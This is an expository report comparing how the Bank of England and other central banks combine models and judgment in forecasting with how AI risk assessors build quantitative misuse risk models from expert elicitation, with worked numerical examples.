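# Combining formal models and expert judgment in institutional AI risk forecasting: the central bank record

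## What central banks and AI risk assessors forecast

A central bank sets interest rates to keep inflation low and stable, and it forecasts the economy to do this. Part of the forecast comes from a formal model, a set of equations or a probability structure that turns stated inputs into a forecast or a risk estimate. The rest comes from judgment, which is any input or change to the forecast that comes from people rather than the model's calculations. Central banks have combined the two for decades, and most now publish their forecasts, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

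In recent years, companies that build advanced AI systems, the governments that oversee them and some research groups have begun trying to estimate how soon AI systems will acquire dangerous abilities and how much harm could follow. Like central banks, they combine models with judgment, but they have far less data. How much they can learn from the central banks' experience depends on how similar the two forecasting tasks are.

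### Why a central bank forecasts

A change in interest rates takes time to affect prices. When rates rise, borrowing becomes more expensive, so households and firms spend less, and firms then find it harder to raise prices. In the studies that staff collected for the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (November 2026), estimates of when the effect on inflation peaks range from about nine months to four years after the change. A committee that waited to see inflation before acting would act late, so it has to act on a forecast.

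The interest rate decision in the same report is a good example. UK consumer price inflation stood at 3.5% in September 2026, against a target of 2%. Conflict in the Middle East had driven up energy prices, but Bank staff had found only limited evidence that other prices and wages were rising as a result. The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), the nine members who set the Bank's interest rate, still raised it from 3.75% to 4%. Eight members voted for this increase and the ninth wanted a larger one. They expected inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027, and they judged that the inflationary pressure already on its way was enough to justify a rise.

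In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, the economist Ben Bernanke (2024) gives communication as the other main reason to forecast. A committee that publishes its outlook can show why it chose a given interest rate, and over time outsiders learn how it will respond to news. This idea is fairly recent. In *Monetary Policy and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Panetta (2025) recalls that fifty years ago the prevailing view was that monetary policy worked by surprising markets. After the inflation of the late 1970s and early 1980s, many central banks gained independence from their governments, and with it a duty to justify their actions. Publication also helps bring inflation back to target, because firms and workers who trust that it will return there set prices and wages accordingly.

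Bernanke adds that forecasts are also useful for testing whether the forecasters understand the economy. Although one miss may be bad luck, a run of misses in the same direction suggests that they misunderstand it.

### What it forecasts, and when it learns the answer

*Central Bank Forecasting* (Binder and Sekkel, 2023) surveys the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada. All four publish forecasts four times a year. At most central banks, the key variables are inflation, total output and unemployment. The Bank of England forecasts three years ahead.

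Central banks can start checking their forecasts within weeks. By November 2026 the Bank of England could report that September's inflation was 0.4 percentage points above its July projection, mainly because motor fuel prices had risen when staff expected them to fall. UK inflation figures never change after publication, but other economic figures sometimes change a lot. In September 2026 the UK's statistics office announced a new way of counting hours worked, which raised estimated growth in output per hour between 2009 and 2024 from around 0.5% a year to nearly 1%. Because of such revisions, the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares most forecasts with the data as they stood three years after the event.

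That evaluation covers 43 quarterly rounds of forecasts, from February 2015 to August 2025. Two three-year forecasts made one quarter apart share eleven of their twelve quarters, so a single energy shock can cause large errors in a dozen of them at once. The whole decade contains only about three separate three-year periods, so even a central bank, with its steady supply of data, has few independent tests of its longer forecasts.

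### Models, judgment and conditions

A statistical model extends patterns in past data, with little or no economic theory. A very simple one might forecast next quarter's inflation as 0.4 plus 0.8 times this quarter's. If inflation is 4% today, the forecast is 3.6% next quarter, then 3.28%, and eventually settles at 2%, but the model doesn't explain why inflation would fall.

A structural model represents how households, firms and other actors behave. One of its equations might make wage growth rise by half a percentage point for each point that unemployment falls below its sustainable rate, and another might turn part of that wage growth into higher prices. If inflation rises in the model, the forecaster can trace the cause. Panetta argues that policymakers need this kind of causal explanation, even though statistical models are sometimes more accurate over short periods. But a structural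 model rests on many assumptions about behaviour, any of which may be false. The Bank of England uses statistical models for the first two quarters of its forecast and builds the rest around a structural model.

Forecasters use judgment when they know something the model leaves out. In autumn 2026, firms suggested to the Bank of England's regional agents that fixed-price contracts and hedging were delaying the rise in their energy costs. Equations fitted to earlier energy shocks would not reflect such contracts. A forecaster who knew about them might subtract 0.2 percentage points from the model's inflation forecast for the next two quarters. An adjustment like this, when written into a model equation, is called an add-factor. According to Bernanke, no central bank relies on models alone, and judgment sometimes dominates.

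"Inflation will be 3% next year if oil costs $100 a barrel" is a conditional forecast, and the oil price is its conditioning assumption. Without the "if" clause, it would be an unconditional forecast. Central banks mostly publish conditional forecasts, often called "projections", but their assumptions differ. Binder and Sekkel found that European Central Bank staff took the future path of interest rates from financial markets, while the Bank of Canada used its own path and each Federal Reserve policymaker assumed the policy they thought appropriate. The Bank of England published one set of forecasts assuming the market path and another assuming constant rates.

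So a bank's central forecast, the single path it publishes as its baseline, may not be what its policymakers expect. They may not believe it if they think the markets are wrong about interest rates. Forecast errors are also harder to interpret, because the interest rate assumption may have been wrong even if the reasoning from it was sound.

Calibration, the last of the basic terms, is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 20% chance. If about ten happen, the forecaster is well calibrated; if 25 happen, the probabilities were far too low. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, since an event with a 20% chance should sometimes happen. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on one day in five, and so gives a 20% chance of rain every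 day, is well calibrated but can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

### The Bernanke review

In May 2023, after inflation had risen sharply, the Bank of England's governing board, the Court of Directors, decided to commission a review of the Bank's forecasting. The Court's chair, David Roberts, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that someone external would lead the review, with support from the Bank's own evaluation office (*Bank of England Forecasting and the Independent Evaluation Office (IEO)*, 2023). In July the Bank named Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve (Bank of England, 2023). The Bank's *Terms of Reference for the Review into Bank's Forecasting and Related Processes* asked for a forward-looking study rather than a verdict on past interest-rate decisions. Bernanke and his team held about 60 interviews and compared the Bank with six other central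 banks. He spent three weeks at the Bank before the November 2023 rate decision and attended the meetings at which the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) made it. His 12 recommendations, published in April 2024, fall under three themes: repairing the data systems, software and models; making the forecast process more useful for the MPC's decisions; and explaining the outlook and its uncertainty better to the public. The Bank committed to acting on all 12 in a news release the same day, *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (Bank of England, 2024).

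### Who estimates AI risk, and what they estimate

No institution plays the role in AI that a central bank plays in monetary policy. The developers of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, assess their own products, partly because laws and codes in the European Union, California and New York now require some form of risk assessment. Government institutes also run tests, and the best known of them, the UK's AI Security Institute, examines new models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries and note that the British one cannot compel a company to hand over a model. An AI institute may depend on the goodwill of the company whose product it is testing, whereas a central bank gets its inflation figures from a statistics office and does not need any particular shop's approval.

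Regulators and legislators have to decide what to do with the results, often without having settled what level of risk they would accept. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks. The MPC, by contrast, has a 2% inflation target set by the government, and everyone can see how far inflation is from it. Finally, research and forecasting groups build models of particular dangers or collect dates and probabilities from specialists and from generalists with good forecasting records.

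These assessors estimate three quantities. The first is the date a capability will arrive, such as the year an AI system will first be able to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The second is the probability of a harm over some period, such as the chance that an AI-assisted attack will cause more than a billion dollars of damage next year. The third is uplift, the increase in the likelihood or size of a harm due to access to an AI system. If 10 of 100 novices complete a hacking exercise with ordinary tools, and 25 of 100 complete it when they can also use an AI model, the uplift on that exercise is 15 percentage points.

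To get from there to a probability of harm, someone has to estimate how many people would attempt a real attack, how often defenders would stop them and how much damage successful attacks would do. A risk model sets out such a chain of steps from an AI capability to a harm, with a probability or size for each step.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to explain why data alone cannot fill in the chain. Standard tests show whether an AI model has an ability, but provide little information about how likely people are to use it or with what consequences. Incident reports are patchy and seldom make clear how much the AI contributed to an attack. The catastrophes of most concern have never happened. Assessors therefore turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from specialists.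 Jackson and colleagues describe it as compensation for the weakness of the tests, an admission that is more telling because several of them build risk models themselves. They also note that experts with no data to start from struggle to give informed answers.

AI risk models therefore depend more on judgment than central bank forecasts do. A Bank of England forecaster uses judgment to adjust equations that economists have fitted to decades of data, while the numbers in an AI risk model often come from judgment in the first place.

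Many assessments contain no numbers at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)

 notes that developers who follow the EU's code of practice may express a risk estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, in figures or in words. An entry such as "unlikely, high impact" may be honest about how little anyone knows. But nobody can check its calibration later unless the developer has also said what range of probabilities "unlikely" covers.

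### Whether the comparison holds

Four differences could make the central bank record a poor guide for AI, and each of them is open to testing.

Central banks can check their forecasts against many more outcomes than AI risk assessors can, though the number available to assessors depends on what they are forecasting. Forecasts of when AI will reach a capability turn out right or wrong, so a track record can build up. Uplift can be tested in experiments, and Jackson and colleagues propose comparing the results with the matching step in a risk model. There are no outcomes to compare with forecasts of catastrophic harm, and it is unclear how far checks on the separate steps can replace a check on the final estimate.

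The economy also seems more stable than the system AI risk assessors study. Most AI risk models describe one route of attack against one assumed state of defence, but attackers, defenders and AI models all change from month to month. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. Economies change too, and Bernanke warns that forecasters who adjust their previous forecast a little each time may be slow to notice. AI assessors may therefore learn more from periods when the economy shifted abruptly than from calm years.

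The rarity of catastrophes is a separate problem from the shortage of data, because waiting does not solve it quickly. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the probability of ten years without one is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the probability is about 99%. A decade without a catastrophe therefore hardly helps forecasters choose between the two estimates, even though they differ tenfold. Inflation forecasters, by contrast, get a new figure every month. The closest equivalents in central banking are recessions and financial crises, which forecasters have a weaker reputation for predicting. Bernanke calls recessions particularly hard to anticipate and recalls that many economists expected one in the United States in 2023 that never came. Even within economics, it is not yet clear whether skill at forecasting ordinary quarters carries over to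 rare events.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. When the MPC expects high inflation, it raises interest rates, which makes inflation lower than it would otherwise have been. Panetta concludes that error will always be part of economic forecasting because people react to policy. Similarly, a developer who forecasts a serious risk may delay a model or add safeguards, and if no harm follows, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the forecast was wrong or the precautions worked. Central banks partly address this problem with conditional forecasts. Staff can rerun an old forecast with the actual energy prices and interest rates to see how much of the error remains. An AI risk assessor could attempt something similar, but only after recording the safeguards and level of model access assumed in the original estimate.

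## How staff judgment enters a central bank's models

The Bank of England spends about six weeks on each quarterly forecast, and people change the numbers at almost every stage. Some changes affect a single price for a few months, while others, such as a revised view of how fast the economy can grow in the long run, affect all three years of the forecast. Monti (2018), in *The Bank of England's forecasting platform*, called the forecasts "ultimately determined by judgement, not models". The models still matter a great deal, because once someone changes one number, the equations determine what happens to the others.

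### A forecast round at the Bank of England

Bernanke's review gives the timetable for the November 2023 forecast. A round begins when the statistics office releases the quarterly national accounts, five to six weeks before the interest rate decision. Staff start from the previous forecast and update it for new data and changes in the conditioning assumptions.

Most of those assumptions come from financial markets. For the Bank of England's November 2026 forecast, staff averaged market prices over the 15 working days to 27 October. Oil for near-term delivery averaged $108 a barrel, and gas was about 65% above its July level. The market path for Bank Rate, the interest rate the MPC sets, rose to 4.9% by the end of 2027. Tax and spending plans come from the government. It published its Budget on 28 October, one week before the MPC's meeting ended, and staff still had to work the measures into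 the forecast.

A central bank that takes its interest rate path from markets does not have to reveal what it expects to do itself, as Coroneo (2025) points out in *Forecasting for monetary policy*. But this path can conflict with paths taken from other sources. In an example from the Bank of England's evaluation report, investors expect the government to spend more than it has announced, and therefore expect higher interest rates. The forecast then includes the higher rates without the extra spending, so it underestimates output growth.

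About five weeks before publication, staff hold a "constraints meeting" to settle the figures for the first two quarters. For inflation, they forecast the parts of the price index separately and add them up. Some parts are nearly known in advance. In November 2026, for example, the regulator's cap on household energy bills was £1,723, and staff could estimate from wholesale prices that it would rise to about £2,150 in early 2027. For output and employment, they use a model that combines business surveys with official data, which arrive less often. Staff then adjust the results for anything the models leave out and constrain the longer forecast to start from these figures, which gives the meeting its name. Meanwhile, a separate team forecasts the world economy, which affects British exports and import prices.

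Beyond those quarters, staff organise the forecast around a structural model, COMPASS (Central Organising Model for Projection Analysis and Scenario Simulation). It is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, which builds up the whole economy from the choices of households and firms that plan ahead. In COMPASS, a rise in interest rates leads households to put off spending. Prices and wages adjust slowly, so weaker spending lowers output as well as inflation. When the economy departs from what the equations imply, the difference appears in the model as "shocks", such as an unexplained rise in demand or a jump in energy costs.

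The version that Bernanke reviewed used 18 data series and had no detailed treatment of banks or energy. It also assumed that people always expect long-run inflation of 2%, so simulated inflation eventually returned to 2% and tended to do so too fast. By 2024 staff had stopped using it to predict the effects of interest rate changes. They mainly used it to combine the output of other models with people's judgments while keeping the accounts consistent. *Decompositions, forecasts and scenarios from an estimated DSGE model* (Albuquerque, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a rebuilt version that includes imported energy, long-run trends that can change and a wider set of shocks.

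*The Bank of England's forecasting platform* (Burgess, Fernandez-Corugedo and colleagues, 2013) introduced COMPASS together with a suite of models that fill gaps in its economics and cross-check its results. One of these, Post Transformation, uses COMPASS output to forecast variables that COMPASS lacks, including unemployment. Another estimates how interest rates and credit conditions affect different sectors of the economy, and a further group forecasts wages. Bernanke found that staff moved results between models by hand, which left them little time to test alternatives.

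MPC members see a provisional forecast at the Benchmark Meeting, three to four weeks before the decision. They question its assumptions, ask for more analysis and add their own judgments over a series of further meetings. They sign off the result in the week before the decision. Since the Bernanke review, a majority of members need only agree that the staff's proposal is a reasonable baseline.

A judgment about second-round effects raised the inflation projection in the Bank's November 2026 forecast. These effects occur when higher energy prices lead workers to seek higher pay to keep up with their bills, and firms raise prices to cover it. The Bank had found little sign of this, but in its central projection it assumed that second-round effects would add a little over 0.5 percentage points to inflation, on average, in the second half of the forecast, about 0.3 points more than it assumed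 in July.

Staff based the figure on a model of wages and prices that Bernanke developed with Olivier Blanchard, applied to the UK and estimated over a period when households were paying close attention to inflation. They used judgment in choosing that model and period. In another scenario in the same report, weak demand prevents any second-round effects. The evidence available in November could support either figure, and the choice between them changes projected inflation by half a percentage point.

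Other judgments are harder to spot because they are built into the models and don't appear as adjustments to a model's output. In the same forecast, staff raised their estimate of how much tax changes affect spending and assumed that the effect takes longer to build than before. The MPC also kept its assumption that output per hour will grow by 1% a year in the long run, while acknowledging that growth could be higher. Both choices affect the forecast for years ahead.

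### How the Federal Reserve and the ECB differ

Staff at the Federal Reserve write the forecast with little or no input from policymakers, circulate it before each policy meeting and publish it only after about five years. The policymakers release their own individual projections, which the staff forecast strongly influences. Staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) also work largely without policymakers, but the bank publishes their forecast without the long delay.

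The ECB's procedure makes it easier to tell judgment from model output. Ciccarelli (2026) explains in *Central Banking economic modelling for forecasting and policy analysis* that staff start from the previous forecast and simulate the effect of new assumptions, new data and any changes in long-run trends. They then apply judgment to the resulting model-based projection. For instance, they might decide that a rise in oil prices will reach consumers faster than usual, or that a surprise in the latest data is a statistical quirk and will fade.

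Separating the model-based projection from the judgment applied afterwards lets staff measure how much judgment contributed in a given round. This measure is incomplete because the model-based projection partly reflects the previous forecast, made three months earlier, which already contained judgments from earlier rounds.

### What an add-factor does

The simplest way to put a judgment into a model is to use an add-factor. Suppose the equation for inflation is 0.8 plus 0.6 times inflation in the previous period, and inflation starts at 4%. A forecaster learns that firms are about to pass on a delayed rise in costs, so she adds 0.5 percentage points to the equation's result for the first period. She then has to decide whether to keep adding it in later periods.

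| Inflation forecast (%) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.20 | 2.72 | 2.43 |
| 0.5 added in period 1 only | 3.70 | 3.02 | 2.61 |
| 0.5 added in every period | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.41 |

If a forecaster adds 0.5 points to the inflation equation in one period only, the equation carries 60% of the extra inflation into each following period, so the effect shrinks to 0.3 points and then to 0.18. If she adds 0.5 points every period, each addition is added to what remains of the earlier ones, and the effect grows to 0.8 points and then to 0.98. The two forecasts are identical in the first period but 0.8 points apart by the third.

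Her view of how long the pressure will last therefore matters more than the size of her first adjustment. To reach 3.41% in the third period with a single adjustment, she would have to add about 2.7 points in the first period. The later periods also matter most for policy. A committee that spends its meeting debating whether the first adjustment should be 0.4 or 0.5 may do better to discuss how long the pressure will last.

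If she never removes the add-factor, inflation settles at 3.25% instead of 2%, the same result she would get by replacing the 0.8 in the equation with 1.3. A permanent add-factor is therefore a change to the model that nobody has tested against past data.

### Adjusting a whole distribution

Many models produce thousands of simulated futures, or draws, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain the forecast is. A forecaster who expects higher average inflation than the draws show can give more weight to the high-inflation draws. Entropic tilting does this while changing the weights as little as possible. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) traces the method to work by Robertson and colleagues in 2005 and describes the result as the distribution closest to the baseline that still fits the new information.

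Each of the *n* draws starts with a weight of 1/*n*. The closest new weights *w* are those that minimise the relative entropy, which is the sum over all draws of *w* × log(*nw*). This sum is zero if the weights stay equal and rises as they move apart. The new weights must add up to one, and the weighted average of the draws must equal the mean the forecaster has chosen. The solution gives a draw with inflation *x* a weight proportional to exp(γ*x*), where γ is a single number that a computer adjusts until the mean is right. A positive γ gives more weight to draws with high inflation, and a negative γ gives more weight to draws with low inflation.

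Suppose the model's draws for inflation follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 point, and the forecaster believes the mean should be 2.5%. Multiplying a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 by exp(γ*x*) moves its centre by γ and leaves its standard deviation unchanged, so γ has to be 0.5. A draw of 3% then gets about 1.65 times the weight of a draw of 2%, and the probability of inflation above 3% rises from 16% to 31%.

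A forecaster who states only a new mean has not said how uncertain the new forecast is. This is easy to miss because the reasons for raising a forecast are often also reasons to be less sure of it. Someone who expects higher inflation because a war has disrupted oil supplies probably also thinks a wider range of outcomes is possible. The forecaster has to state that second judgment separately, for example by giving a percentile that the new distribution must match.

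With distributions of other shapes, tilting can change the spread, but only as a by-product of the arithmetic. If a model gives equal chances to inflation of 1%, 2% and 3%, tilting the mean to 2.5% reduces the standard deviation from 0.82 to 0.69, even though nobody has become more confident. Tilting also cannot add outcomes that the model left out. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) notes that the method preserves the range of possible values. If no draw has inflation above 6%, the tilted forecast also gives that outcome zero probability.

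Tilting has one clear advantage over an add-factor when each draw covers several variables. If draws with high inflation also tend to have high wage growth, giving them more weight raises the wage forecast too, and the whole forecast stays consistent with the model. But a forecaster who expects higher inflation because of a rise in sales tax may see no reason for wages to go up, and tilting will raise the wage forecast anyway. With an add-factor, the forecaster has to choose which equation to change, and so has to name a cause.

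Entropic tilting suits cases where outside information is better than the model's own. *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning* (2022) cites 2017 work by Krüger, Clark and Ravazzolo, who used tilting to bring outside estimates of current conditions into a statistical model's forecasts. At its constraints meeting, the Bank deals with a similar problem by imposing near-term figures on the longer forecast.

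### Pooling several forecasts

Forecasters can also combine the forecasts of several models, usually by averaging them. If one model forecasts inflation of 3% and another 4%, and the outcome is 3.4%, the average misses by 0.1 points. When two models are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging reduces the typical error by about 30%. It helps much less when an energy shock pushes every model's error in the same direction.

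Some pooling methods give more weight to models that have fitted the data well. Coroneo reports that simple averages are still difficult to beat, although there is some evidence that weighted averages do better for inflation. In the 2000s the Bank of England pooled the results of a suite of statistical models to produce what *Forecast combination and the BoE suite of statistical forecasting models* (2007) calls "judgement-free" forecasts of inflation and output growth. Someone still had to choose which models to include and how to weight them. But the pooled forecasts were a useful check on the main forecast because no one could adjust them each quarter to fit a preferred story, and the Bank treated them as one input among many.

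### When adjustments hide a faulty model

Staff at the Bank typically add each round's adjustments to those of earlier rounds and keep a record of them. Bernanke accepts that changing a forecast gradually is sensible more often than not, but he worries about the times when the economy has changed or a model is wrong. Each small adjustment may improve the next forecast, so nobody has to investigate why the model needs repeated correction.

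To illustrate, suppose a model uses the equation from the add-factor example, in which inflation equals 0.8 plus 0.6 times the previous period's rate. Actual inflation is more persistent and equals 0.4 plus 0.8 times the previous period's rate. Both equations settle at 2%, but the model's forecasts get there too quickly, which is the fault Bernanke describes in COMPASS.

When inflation is 4%, the model forecasts 3.2% for the next period and the outcome is 3.6%. It then forecasts 2.96%, against an outcome of 3.28%, and in the period after that 2.77%, against 3.02%. Staff who add about 0.3 points each time will build up a good record, and the faulty equation will stay in use. A shock then pushes inflation down to 1%. The model's next forecast is 1.4%, which is now too high, as the outcome is 1.2%. Adding the usual 0.3 points raises the forecast to 1.7% and the error from 0.2 to 0.5 points.

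To catch such faults earlier, Bernanke's fifth recommendation is that staff report significant errors and their sources, especially errors that surprises in energy prices or other conditioning assumptions cannot explain. He also wants staff to regularly re-examine the models involved and any variable for which judgment keeps overriding the model. Staff and MPC members would then meet to consider whether to break clearly from an assumption instead of making another small adjustment. Coroneo supports keeping detailed records, because without them nobody can work out later whether a judgment helped.

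The same analysis can test for groupthink, which critics sometimes accuse central banks of. Bernanke argues that groupthink is probably not the problem if most errors come from unpredictable events, such as a jump in gas prices. But the Bank may need to listen to more people who disagree with it if most errors come from faults that staff and policymakers repeatedly failed to correct.

This advice is hard to apply. Staff who rebuild a model after every miss will fit it to noise, and Bernanke does not say how many misses should lead to a change. Any such number would be partly arbitrary, because there are so few independent tests of the longer forecasts. Still, a run of adjustments in the same direction is a warning that staff can see without waiting three years, if they look at the whole run and not just the latest adjustment.

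Taylor (2026), an economist who joined the MPC in 2024, reports in his speech *Central reservations* that Bank staff have moved away from making small adjustments to old assumptions and towards rebuilding the analysis from first principles. He also thinks that the old method, combined with the assumption about interest rates, did damage until recently.

### The trouble with the market path

Readers use the MPC's inflation forecasts for two or three years ahead to infer what it will do with interest rates. If forecast inflation ends up below 2% on the market path for interest rates, readers conclude that the MPC considers that path too high and will probably set lower rates. If it ends up above 2%, they conclude the opposite. MPC members know this, and according to Taylor, they sometimes had to make quite large judgmental adjustments to send the message they wanted when the forecast strayed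 too far from 2%.

Bernanke had already warned against adjusting a forecast to offset a conditioning assumption that the MPC disagrees with. Such an adjustment misleads markets about the interest rates the MPC thinks it needs to meet its target, and can make the MPC appear to endorse a market rate path that it doubts.

Taylor's main example runs from February 2025 to February 2026. During this period, the market path for interest rates tended to rise in its later years, sometimes to well above any plausible estimate of the neutral rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Bank staff and Taylor both put the neutral rate at about 3%.

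Part of the rise was probably a risk premium, the extra return investors want for bearing the risk that interest rates will move. Investors surveyed by the Bank expected lower rates than the market path implied. Taylor accepts that high market rates belong in the forecast, since they make borrowing more expensive whatever their cause, but he objects to treating them as a prediction of what the MPC will do.

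In COMPASS, interest rates this high pull inflation down in the second and third years. To take an invented example, suppose the model gives inflation of 1.5% in the third year, but the published forecast is 2%. When staff run the published forecast back through COMPASS, the model attributes the half-point difference to a positive demand shock, meaning that people spend more than its equations can explain. Taylor shows that the forecasts of this period did imply such shocks, and that they lasted throughout the forecast.

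The MPC's forecasts assumed that consumption and investment would rebound as the economy grew and interest rates returned to normal. But households kept saving more than expected, and the MPC repeatedly revised its inflation forecasts down and its estimates of spare capacity up. Because each forecast started from the last one, such distortions could build up from round to round. Taylor concludes that a central bank should not have to predict shocks, which are unpredictable by definition, to get inflation back to its target.

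The argument is persuasive on its central point, because a built-in assumption of extra demand would produce errors that persist in one direction. The size of the problem is less certain, because Taylor's estimates come from COMPASS and depend on its neutral rate. If the true neutral rate were 4%, the same market path would hold the economy back less, and the model would need smaller demand shocks to reach 2%. Taylor also says only that the framework contributed to the errors.

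There is broader evidence that the market path is a poor guide to what the Bank will do. Coroneo compared it with actual rates since 2004 and found that markets wrongly expected rates to rise in 2010 and 2011. In the years just before her 2025 paper, they expected lower rates than the MPC went on to set. The Bank therefore cannot correct the market path by subtracting a constant amount.

Some central banks, including the Federal Reserve, avoid the market path. Sweden's Riksbank publishes its own path for interest rates, which staff produce with a model, and Taylor leans towards this approach. One objection is that nine MPC members would never agree on a path, but Taylor replies that they already use the market path without agreeing with it. Coroneo suggests handing the whole forecast to staff, who could use a path from their models without revealing what the policymakers intend. Bernanke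 thought publishing the MPC's own path would be so consequential that he left it for the Bank to consider later.

In November 2026 the Bank was still using the market path. Its central projection had inflation falling to 2.0% at the end of 2028 and 1.8% a year later, with Bank Rate still at 4.7%. This time the MPC let the forecast end below the target. The Bank also published the interest rates that simple policy rules would give for the same projection, and beyond the near term they were somewhat lower than the market path.

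## How expert estimates enter AI risk models

AI risk modellers have so little data that they ask specialists for most of the numbers in their models. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for building such models, both from members of their own group. One is to build detailed scenarios of particular attacks, and the other is to map the wider set of causes that make attacks more or less dangerous.

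### From a scenario to a number

The scenario method comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025). They first choose which attacks to model, describing each by its attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks, existing classifications give 560 combinations. The researchers drop unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and mostly keep those that have a long history or in which AI seems likely to help. This favours familiar attacks, which they consider acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months, but it might miss an attack that only AI makes possible.

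Modellers then divide each scenario into the number of attempts, the probability that each step succeeds, and the harm from a successful attack. In misuse scenarios, they split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries, because AI could bring in new attackers or speed up existing ones. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and show more clearly where AI helps. But if modellers divide an attack too finely, experts may each picture a different version of every step, and the combined estimate may not match an attack any of them had in mind.

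In an invented example, attackers make 20 attempts a year, each attack has three steps, and each success costs $50 million.

| | Without AI | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 20 |
| Probability of step 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability of step 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Probability of step 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability that an attack succeeds | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.4 | 1.2 |
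| Expected harm a year | $20 million | $60 million |

AI adds 0.1 to the probability of every step, but the increase at the third step raises expected harm the most because it doubles that step's probability. A safeguard that kept the third step at 0.1 would hold expected harm to $30 million a year, compared with $50 million for one that kept the first step at 0.5. Finding such bottlenecks is one of the main reasons to build a risk model.

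Murray and colleagues estimate the baseline, the column without AI, from past incident rates and case studies, and a specialist reviews each model. They tested this review once by sending a reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

Past data are a weaker guide to cyberattacks than to inflation, because victims often keep attacks quiet and failed attempts leave few records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure of frequency, probability and harm. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. The two figures measure different things, but a modeller who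 used reported losses as the baseline would start about 30 times lower.

### Asking the experts

To estimate the effect of AI, modellers need evidence of what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. Experiments with human participants are more informative, but they are expensive and soon go out of date, while a benchmark is cheap to run on each new system. The benchmark has to be hard enough that the best systems still fail much of it, and its tasks should range from easy to difficult.

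The experts then estimate how likely an attacker with full access to an AI system is to complete this step, if a given task is the hardest the system can solve more than nine times in ten. The modellers repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve from benchmark performance to probability. They can then read estimates off the curve for new AI systems, or for ones that do not exist yet, without consulting the experts again. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had earlier piloted this method with one benchmark and one step in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

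The questioning follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates in several rounds and learn about one another's answers in between. Each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The group then discusses the answers and the reasons for them. Everyone estimates again in private, and the modellers combine these second estimates.

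A single cyber model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. One has ten factors, so with five tasks for each, an expert has to produce 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. To save effort, the modellers leave out any probability already above 85% without AI, since AI can't raise it by much.

### From ranges to a distribution

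An expert's range and best guess don't show how likely the values in between are, so the modellers fit a curve to them. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they use the related PERT distribution. Its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are the ends of the curve and *m* is its peak. If a curve for the number of attempts runs from 10 to 60 and peaks at the best guess of 20, its mean is 25, which is higher than the best guess because the upper tail is longer.

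A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for every factor, combines the values into an estimate of annual harm, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution of expected harm.

In each draw, all the values come from the same expert, which can change the result. Suppose one expert gives the three steps in the example probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. Averaging them step by step gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, as in the table, and expected harm of $60 million. But the first expert's figures imply $12 million and the second's imply $168 million, which average $90 million. Averaging each step separately loses the information that the second expert is more pessimistic about all three steps.

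The resulting distribution shows how unsure the experts are about average annual harm, but not how much harm varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably understates total harm when rare disasters cause much of it, and they recommend modelling such disasters separately.

### The cyber models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They also used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them).

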